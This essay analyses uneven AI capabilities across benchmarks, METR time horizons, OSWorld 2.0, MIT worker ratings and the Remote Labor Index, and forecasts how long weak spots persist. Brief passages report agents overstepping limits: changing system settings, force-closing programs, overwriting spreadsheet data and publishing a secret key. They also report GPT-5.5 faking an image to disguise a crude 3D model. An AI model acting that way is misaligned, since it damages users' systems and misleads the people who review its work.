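Some more recent evidence comes from comparing a company's small and large models. On ARC-AGI-1, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 96.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games whose rules the player has to discover, Haiku scored 2.8%, Sonnet 72.4%, and Anthropic's top model, Fable 5.2, 97.7%. Larger models thus seem to have fewer severe weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks, and a small model can have such a weakness even if it scores well on an older test.

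But companies rarely disclose how large their models are, and they may train the more expensive ones differently. Newer training can also matter more than size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came out four weeks after Fable 5.1, a model from a higher tier, and beat it 55.7% to 30.5% on Kelly and colleagues' vision families. At Google, the midrange Gemini 4 Neon had a higher overall family score than the flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8% against 80.5%). Larger models are better on the whole, but scale doesn't reliably fix a particular weak spot.

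### What reasoning training has changed

Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a question before answering. This is indirect evidence about reasoning training, because a model trained this way may do unusually badly when it can't use that training. Still, the effects on text and pictures are very different.

| Model (lower → highest effort) | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
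|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (no reasoning → high) | 2.2% → 69.6% | 14.9% → 29.2% |

Without much reasoning, three of these five models did better on the pictures than on the mathematical questions. The familiar pattern of excellent mathematics and poor picture scores appeared only once they could reason at length. Averaged over all 18 models, extra reasoning raised the family score by 28.5 points for following strict constraints, 26.0 for reordering or editing strings of text, and only 1.9 for counting objects in a picture.

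Whether reasoning made a model more uneven depended on its starting scores. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the gap between vision and mathematics grew from 11.7 points, with vision ahead, to 27.6, with mathematics ahead. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap shrank from 26.5 points to 8.1, because the model was already good at vision and reasoning raised its mathematics to a similar level.

ClockBench comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning training, because the early leaderboard in its *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* includes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The ordinary version read 39.4% of the clocks, while the version trained to reason read 14.4%. GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% in its reasoning version at high effort. The versions also differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not be the only cause of the gaps. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the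 clock* reports that changing the amount of reasoning made little difference at launch.

The disadvantage was temporary. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum effort, led the same benchmark a year later. Reasoning training reduced some of the oldest weaknesses of language models, such as arithmetic and strict step-by-step procedures. In many models it also widened the gap between these skills and vision, at least until developers improved vision by other means. Morris and colleagues suspected that training on checkable tasks might increase jaggedness by rewarding progress on specific goals, and these results partly support that suspicion.

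More work on an image doesn't always help with harder images either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks with scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images closely. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, getting all three attempts right on 64% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% against 59%). Poor vision matters less for AI research when researchers can give a model the numbers behind a graph instead of the image, which they often can.

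### How the choice of questions distorts the picture

Benchmark makers look for questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the organizers tested every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) notes that, as a result, GPT-4o scored 2.7% at the benchmark's release and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8%. Kelly and colleagues used the same method for easy questions. Once models solve a benchmark, researchers lose interest and build a harder one.

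This means that benchmarks will always show weak spots, whether or not the number of weak spots is falling. Suppose models could do all but 1,000 of the tasks in some field this year, and all but ten next year. A benchmark built from the remaining failures would start near zero in both years, and a reader who saw only the two scores would conclude that nothing had changed. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported another low starting score, 12% for the best model, on a new test of valuable work that includes AI research. The score means little unless the reader knows how the tasks were chosen and how well people do on them.

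In *On Jaggedness* (May 2026), Coey wrote that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was growing, because the best kept rising while the worst stayed well below human level. This claim calls for caution because the worst performance found depends on how hard people search for it. If thousands of users look for failures, they will find worse ones than a few researchers would, even if the model has improved. Coey also calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator. He argues that by the time a very jagged AI matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at most others.

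It is more informative to ask how long a weakness lasts after someone has put it into a test.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (best OpenAI model) | 7.8% | 99.95% | 8 weeks |
| Humanity's First Exam (GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Astra) | 54.2% | 92.4% | 4 months |
| ClockBench (best model) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 12 months |

These examples suggest that known weak spots now tend to last months or a few years. They support the view that the tail will be short, but the sample is biased, because a published benchmark gives developers a target and all three benchmarks consist of short tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was also very uneven across models, with several small or openly available ones still scoring below 6% in October and November.

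Weak spots that are hard to test may last longer, and benchmarks can miss them. A benchmark needs tasks that models can attempt and that someone can grade at reasonable cost. This leaves out most work that takes months, depends on what colleagues know, or has no agreed right answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the group's standard for its employees.

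Mollick describes a case in which the missing abilities were mundane. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are detailed surveys of medical evidence. The model did the equivalent of about twelve years of human work in two days and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but people still had to deal with them. A benchmark that gave the model all the relevant files at the start would not have revealed the problem.

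## Time horizons in different domains

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since 60% on one test may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. They also don't show how many years separate a weak skill from a strong one. Time horizons help with both problems because they measure every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If we know the horizons in two domains and how fast each is growing, we can estimate how long one domain will lag behind the other.

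The best-known estimates are on METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025.

### How a horizon is estimated

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

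If H is the model's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a person, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(H/t)))

When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, where β is the slope. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

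A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, and a model's success rate can vary widely among them. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon can therefore keep growing while it still fails at particular tasks.

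### The comparison of July 2025

METR's original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Nearly all of its tasks involved software or research, so the pace might have been specific to that kind of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks.

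METR combined published scores with measured or estimated times for humans to complete the tasks. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to calculate both the horizon and the slope. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

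| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use here means operating ordinary programs and websites, mostly by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. METR measured self-driving by the time between failures of Tesla's system, which doubled about 0.6 times a year. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

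That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because all the evidence except the driving data came from benchmarks. METR points out that people may build benchmarks mainly for skills that are likely to improve soon. A skill that is barely improving may therefore have no benchmark. The study also covered hardly any of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

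There are also domains where a time horizon makes little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That length is a poor measure of the model's ability, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although more expensive jobs presumably take longer. Where length has so little to do with difficulty, researchers can't use a growing horizon to predict when the hardest tasks will become feasible.

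### From a gap in ability to a lag in time

Suppose that AI can take over the tasks in a domain once its horizon there reaches some level H*. If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, the wait is

T = D × log2(H*/H)

If two domains have the same doubling time D, the lag between them is D multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons, whatever the level H* is. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so the weaker domain reaches any given level 1.9 years after the stronger one if the doubling time is four months, and 3.3 years after it if the doubling time is seven months. The 1.9-year lag agrees with METR's own estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

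Large errors in the gap therefore have little effect on the estimated lag. If time horizons double every four months, a 100-fold gap means a lag only about five months longer than a 40-fold gap does.

Differences in doubling time have a much larger effect. The table below shows how long four hypothetical domains would take to reach horizons of one working day (8 hours) and one working month (167 hours).

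| Present horizon | Doubling time | Wait until 8 hours | Wait until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 4 months | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 minutes | 4 months | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 minutes | 20 months | 3.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 2 minutes | 20 months | 13.2 years | 20.5 years |

The second domain's time horizon starts at one-fiftieth of the first's and stays 1.9 years behind. The third domain starts level with the first, so measuring both today would show no gap, but its time horizon grows at the pace of self-driving. It is three years behind by the time it reaches a working day and nearly nine years behind by the time it reaches a working month.

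A long residual tail is therefore much more likely to come from a task that improves slowly than from one that starts far behind. Driving isn't part of AI research, so the question is whether any necessary research task improves as slowly as driving did. METR's study can't answer this, but METR likewise writes that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on how quickly the last skills to be automated improve.

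The formula leaves out possible differences between domains in the required level H*. A skill that people use for only a minute at a time, such as reading a graph, may not need a long horizon. The formula also leaves out possible changes in the doubling time. A January 2026 METR note by one of the original paper's main authors mentions a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. That model's date for the first fully automated coder moves between 2028 and 2050, depending on how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon gets.

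When AI can automate a task also depends on how reliable it must be. According to the METR note, some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 80 seconds at 98%. If horizons double every four months, a task that needs 98% reliability would become feasible 2.2 years later than an equally long task that needs only 50%. If they double every seven months, it would become feasible 3.8 years later. Either lag is longer than the one for visual computer use in 2025.

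The calculation extends the curve well beyond what the data support. To measure even a 99% horizon, researchers would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could contain mistakes. METR's test suite is far too small for that. But the size of the effect suggests that tasks where errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect could be among the last that still need people, even in domains where AI is otherwise strong.

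### Did computer use catch up?

In 2025 METR had little data on domains with short horizons and wrote that it did not know whether they would show "catch-up growth or stagnation". The main example was *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. People completed 72.4% of them, while the best model tested in the original April 2024 paper completed 12.2%.

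Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results since July 2025, when the benchmark's makers corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original paper | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
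| April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialized in computer use | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

A system that chose among ten attempts narrowly passed the human score in December 2025, with 72.6%. Single models passed it in April 2026. The highest score on Yutori's list is 90.2%, from a system built around models that can also write code.

These scores give a crude answer to METR's question. If all the tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, the rise from 12.2% to 86.0% would mean the horizon doubled 6.3 times in 28 months, or about once every four and a half months. A slope of 0.4 would give three months per doubling, and a slope of 0.9 nearly seven. These rates are all within or close to the range METR found for software and mathematics, so computer use seems to have kept pace with the stronger domains without clearly catching up. If domains grow steadily at similar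 rates, a 50-fold gap between them remains, but the weaker domain reaches each milestone only a few years later.

Models can score higher on OSWorld without improving as much at using what they see on the screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks require only a terminal, where the user types commands as text. In another 30%, typed commands and short Python programs can replace much of the intended clicking. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so the highest scores may be close to the maximum achievable, depending on how many errors remain.

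Whether a model clicks through a menu or writes a program that does the same thing matters little for the timing of automation. A model that is good at code can avoid some of the tasks that need good vision. This was at least partly possible on almost half of OSWorld's tasks, which counts against the fourth premise of the argument for a slow finish, that researchers can't get around weak spots in this way. Most AI research is done on computers that accept typed commands, so the same workaround should often be available.

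### Longer computer tasks

By the summer of 2026, the original benchmark was so easy that it could not distinguish between the best models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced it with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in the user's email, compares them with bank records and takes missing employee details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. It also has to notice an inconsistency in the documents and ask the user about it. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them.

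Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result when *OSWorld 2.0* was released, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the original benchmark. For several other models, the paper also reports full completion rates grouped by how long annotators expected a skilled person to need for each task.

| Expected human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
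|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Neither model completed any of the 17 longest tasks. This could partly be bad luck, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 17 about one time in six. The models' poor results on shorter tasks are more striking. Even on tasks under 45 minutes, success rates were far below 50%, so the models' horizons for this kind of work were probably much shorter than that.

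The time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to which short tasks the models could do. Judging by the average partial score of five models, only 11% of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour were easy, and 44% were hard. XLANG Lab concludes that the trends METR found for software apply only partly to general computer use. A short task can be difficult if it requires quick reactions or careful visual checks. In a hotel booking task, for example, an advertisement kept moving across the screen. The model located the button that closes it, but by the time it clicked, the button had moved.

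#### Why the models failed

OSWorld's makers had earlier observed that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures, according to METR's 2025 study. By June 2026, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, basic screen control was no longer the main problem. The models lost track of requirements, overlooked messages that arrived partway through a task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They often submitted work without checking it. Recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of their activity.

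In one task, the models had to approve purchase orders while colleagues sent messages that changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have kept. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed one approval. In another, the models had to build a support bracket in design software from an engineering drawing. The brackets looked plausible, but their geometry was wrong.

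So one weakness largely disappeared within about two years, and longer tasks then exposed others. This is a problem for forecasts that treat "computer use" as a single lagging skill. Full automation may require solving several problems in sequence, some of which nobody can identify until the earlier ones are solved. But the newer failures are less specific to computer use. Better memory for instructions and more careful checking would presumably help with software and research too, so developers have strong reasons to work on them.

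The shortcuts also caused problems. In about a third of their attempts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for instance by changing system settings or forcing a program to close. One agent published a project that had a secret access key in one of its files. Workarounds can speed up automation only if people don't have to spend much time checking for such damage.

#### Scores since the release

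Results improved quickly, but they are hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 leads the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that an August revision changed the tasks and grading, and that some companies report only a subset of tasks that runs offline. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1.

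| Model | Version and source | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, benchmark's makers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0 with modified tasks and grading, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0 offline subset, OpenAI | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1 offline subset, Anthropic | – | 79.5% |
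| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 offline subset, Anthropic | – | 89.3% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by seven points, so part of the apparent progress between versions is due to the test or the way the companies ran it. Snorkel AI also lists a second run of Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning effort setting, in which the model fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks. When both were tested on OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 scored 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1.

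Models are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of real delays, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower partial score (65.7%).

Full completion is a more useful measure than partial scores for judging the length of the tail. A model that passes nine tenths of the checkpoints may still leave a person to find the missing tenth, which can take longer than fixing it. The best full-completion rate more than doubled soon after the release, but more than half of the tasks still contained at least one error. The partial scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 come without full-completion rates, so it is unclear how far the newest models have reduced the share of incomplete tasks.

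### The limits of METR's newer measurements

METR doesn't appear to have repeated the 2025 comparison with current models. In September 2026, its page still referred readers to the 2025 study for other domains, and it listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, or the models released that autumn.

Even in software, the best models have become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. The METR note from January 2026 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, which corresponds to 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error that affected its measurements. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

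Wide error bars matter less for the long-run trend than for any single model. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so an error of a factor of two or three in one model's horizon hardly changes the average doubling time. But wide error bars make it hard to tell whether the pace has changed recently, and therefore whether a weak domain has begun to catch up.

A more basic limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified, and automatically graded. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish equivalent work much sooner. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and their results look considerably worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automated tests.

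This makes it hard to say what a horizon of several months would mean. People usually work with others on projects of that length, and METR's suite has no tasks in which a model interacts with a person. METR also warns in its note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its mistakes are likely to be more complicated, so each one can take people longer to sort out.

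METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons grew at the same rate in every domain, a thousand-fold range would put the domain with the shortest horizon 3.3 years behind the one with the longest if horizons doubled every four months, or 5.8 years behind if they doubled every seven. The range within AI research should be narrower, because physical work probably has the shortest horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, according to the METR note. But research also includes long projects in which people decide, month after month, which results to trust and what to try next. Nobody appears to have measured a horizon for that kind of work, or how fast it is growing.

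## Workers' ratings of AI output on thousands of job tasks

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a computer can grade. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested models on a much wider range of work and asked people who do that work to judge the answers. The group's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) introduced the study in April, and the team, led by Matthias Mertens, kept collecting ratings until July. The results cover 41 models, 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

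The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 turned them into short, realistic scenarios. In one, a restaurant's payment system fails, and a waiter has to write three checks by hand, with happy-hour discounts and separate taxes on food and alcohol. In another, a manufacturer wants a nine-month program to train future supervisors. Each model answered in at most 700 words.

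The raters lived in the US and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rated five models' answers to a scenario on a scale of 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a success, meaning the answer was usable without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. One failed answer to the restaurant scenario charged two customers $6 each for half an appetizer when the discounted price was $3.

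### Crashing waves and rising tides

The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours. The researchers used these estimates to distinguish two ways AI might improve.

In a "crashing wave", models complete almost all tasks up to a certain length and almost none that are much longer. As they improve, they quickly go from almost always failing at a narrow band of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success declines only slightly as tasks get longer, and models improve gradually at all of them. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over but a tide rises around everyone.

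If progress comes in waves, AI would barely improve at the last tasks until shortly before it took them over. If it comes like a tide, models would already be doing those tasks some of the time. There would be no sharp threshold, but occasional failures could continue for many years.

The workers' ratings look much more like gradual improvement across many tasks than sudden jumps on a few. When a task is ten times as long, the success rate falls by only six or seven percentage points, a decline about a quarter as steep as the one the researchers found in METR's data. In mid-2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, this had risen to over 70%, and success rates had improved at a similar pace for shorter and longer tasks.

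The fitted curve implies that the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 each year. At that pace, the success rate on a task would take nearly 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. But hardly any tasks started that low. In mid-2024, the expected success rate was already 44% for tasks that take about five days and 67% for tasks that take six minutes.

However, a smooth average doesn't show that models improve smoothly at each task. The average would also rise smoothly if models went from always failing to always succeeding at each task, on a different date for each one. Workers rated at most two scenarios per task, which is too few to distinguish gradual improvement from a sudden switch.

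An overall failure rate of 3% could mean that models fail on 3% of attempts at any task, in which case people would have to catch occasional errors everywhere. It could also mean that models always fail at 3% of the tasks, and people would have to keep doing those tasks themselves. Retrying helps only in the first case, and it may not always help even then, since Kelly and colleagues found that errors are tied to particular questions.

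### Newer models, larger models and job families

Newer models did better on tasks of all lengths, while the advantage of larger models was greatest on short tasks. The following success rates come from the study's fitted curves. Large models are those with more than 100 billion parameters.

| Comparison | 10-minute task | 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Small → large models | 63% → 73% | 52% → 58% |
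| Models from 2023–24 → models from 2025 | 63% → 71% | 49% → 59% |

The researchers suggest that models may need extra training to combine many short steps into long tasks. If so, making models larger would not be enough to automate the longest tasks quickly. However, newer models did not have the same problem.

Success also varied by job family, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The families closest to AI research were near the bottom, with 55.6% for computer and mathematical work and 54.8% for life, physical and social science. These averages include old and small models, so they understate what the best models could do.

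If every job family improved at the fitted pace, legal work would be about two years behind installation and repair, and computer and mathematical work about a year and a half behind. These lags are modest, but each family contains many different tasks, and a few could lag much further without changing the average much. The test was also narrow. The models scored high on repair work, but they only had to write about repairs.

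### How long it takes to remove the last failures

The study can also be used to calculate a time horizon. For the best models of late 2025, the fitted curve gives a 50% horizon of roughly 1,000 hours, far beyond the range of the data, and an 80% horizon of less than five minutes. The horizon at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates for software. But the curve is so shallow that even a small improvement in the success rate moves the horizon a long way, which is why the researchers prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

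By that measure, progress was slower. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If it keeps halving at a constant pace, the time it takes to fall from F₀ to F is

T = h × log2(F₀/F)

where h is the halving time. Going from 30% to 3% takes 3.32 halvings, or about 7 to 9 years. Starting in late 2025, that would mean sometime between the end of 2032 and the end of 2034.

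The researchers' own projection is somewhat faster. They assume that the *odds* of failure shrink by the same factor each year, so the failure rate halves more quickly as it falls, eventually about every 1.7 years. The table compares the two methods for a task with a 30% failure rate.

| Failure rate falls from 30% to | Halving every 2.2 years | Halving every 2.8 years | Researchers' fitted curve |
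|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 3% | 7.3 years | 9.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 1% | 10.8 years | 13.7 years | 9.1 years |

The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030. The simpler calculation gives a consistent result of about 90% to 92% at the start of 2030 for a task that began at 70%. For answers as good as an average worker's, the researchers expect nearly perfect success rates by about 2035.

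Both calculations assume that AI keeps improving as it did between mid-2024 and late 2025. The researchers regard their projection as an upper bound, because spending on computing power may not keep growing as fast and improvements in algorithms may be slowing. On the other hand, the newest model in the study came out in August 2025, and AI has since taken on much more of the work of developing new models. Little more than a year of data isn't enough to tell which of these effects will be larger.

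It is also unclear how low the failure rate has to get. The raters saw only AI answers, so nobody knows how often they would have rejected a competent colleague's work. If they would have rejected 5% of it, a model with a 5% failure rate would match people, and some of the later years in the table wouldn't matter. For work where a single undetected error is very damaging, even 1% may be too high.

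### What the sample leaves out

The researchers selected tasks that suited language models. They had GPT-4 judge whether a text-only model could save people more than 10% of their time on each of O\*NET's 18,786 tasks, and 11,768 passed. GPT-5 then checked that each scenario needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information. These filters were reasonable for a survey about text, but they removed many of the tasks likely to be automated last, so the results can't show that AI's abilities are even across work as a whole.

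In real jobs, people often have to find the relevant information first. They may need to open files, ask a colleague, or notice that an instruction no longer makes sense. Murray quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates don't mean that "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today".

The 700-word limit makes results on the longest tasks especially hard to interpret. Raters estimated that tasks like designing the supervisor training program could take up to a week, but the models had to describe their design in about a page and a half. The researchers point out that the limit could have hurt the models on long tasks. It could also have helped them, because a short plan leaves out most of the details that could go wrong when someone carries it out. That may be one reason success fell so little as tasks got longer.

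### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested complete projects instead. They collected 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, animated videos, architectural plans, data analysis and web games. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. AI agents received the client's brief and input files and had to produce all the finished files. Three people then compared the result with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good or better.

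The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it was among the best models in the MIT study. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes.

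Scores rose quickly over the following months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher early figure of 16.1%. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard later that month. Nobody appears to have published a score for the models released that autumn.

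The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% multiplied the odds of success by 7.3 in about eight months, compared with a factor of 1.5 per year on the MIT tasks. Part of the gain came from a better setup. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, up from $30 at launch. Agents still failed 84.2% of projects, down from 97.5%.

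Human evaluators also remain necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it made was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, a kind of computer work that agents still do badly.

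People took an average of 11.4 minutes to evaluate a project, less than 2% of the median time it took to do one. The evaluators had a professional's finished version beside them, which clients and research managers don't have when they commission something new. Checking that quick would hardly slow down automated work, but it may take longer without a finished version for comparison, and someone still has to repair the projects that fail.

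### Why task scores are high and project scores low

One reason is that the MIT tasks need only text, while many of the freelance projects involve pictures, sound or 3D models. Agents did comparatively well on the projects that mostly involved writing reports or code for charts.

The standards also differ. On an MIT task of median length, models from 2025 produced a usable answer about 64% of the time, but only about 53% of their answers were as good as an average worker's, and about 30% were better. The Remote Labor Index requires work at least as good as a paid specialist's. This stricter standard explains some of the gap, but not the drop from 53% on the MIT task to 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

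A project can also fail because of a single bad part. Suppose it has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is wrong, and errors in different parts are independent. If each part has a chance p of being right, the project's chance of success is p^10.

| Success on each part | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

The number of parts is made up, but the example shows how a model could do well on most tasks and fail at nearly all projects, and how project scores could rise quickly after a long period near zero. In this example, improving from 70% to 83% on each part produces roughly the rise seen on the Remote Labor Index.

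But this can't be the whole explanation, because longer projects should have more parts and so fail more often. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not decline with the time a project took a professional and, if anything, rose slightly. Agents failed at some work that is quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. So on freelance projects, as on the MIT tasks, length is a poor guide to which work AI will take over last.

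Some of the difficulty may lie outside the individual tasks. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay by one of the engineers behind Google Docs, argues that people learn things during one part of a project that change how they do the others. The first version of Google Docs took about four months to build, with a team of three who could keep the whole system in their heads. The author's next company spent about 100 person-years on a system for analyzing computer logs. That work required long-term planning, spotting patterns in months of failures, and noticing which of the team's own methods weren't working, none of which would appear as a separate item on a list of tasks.

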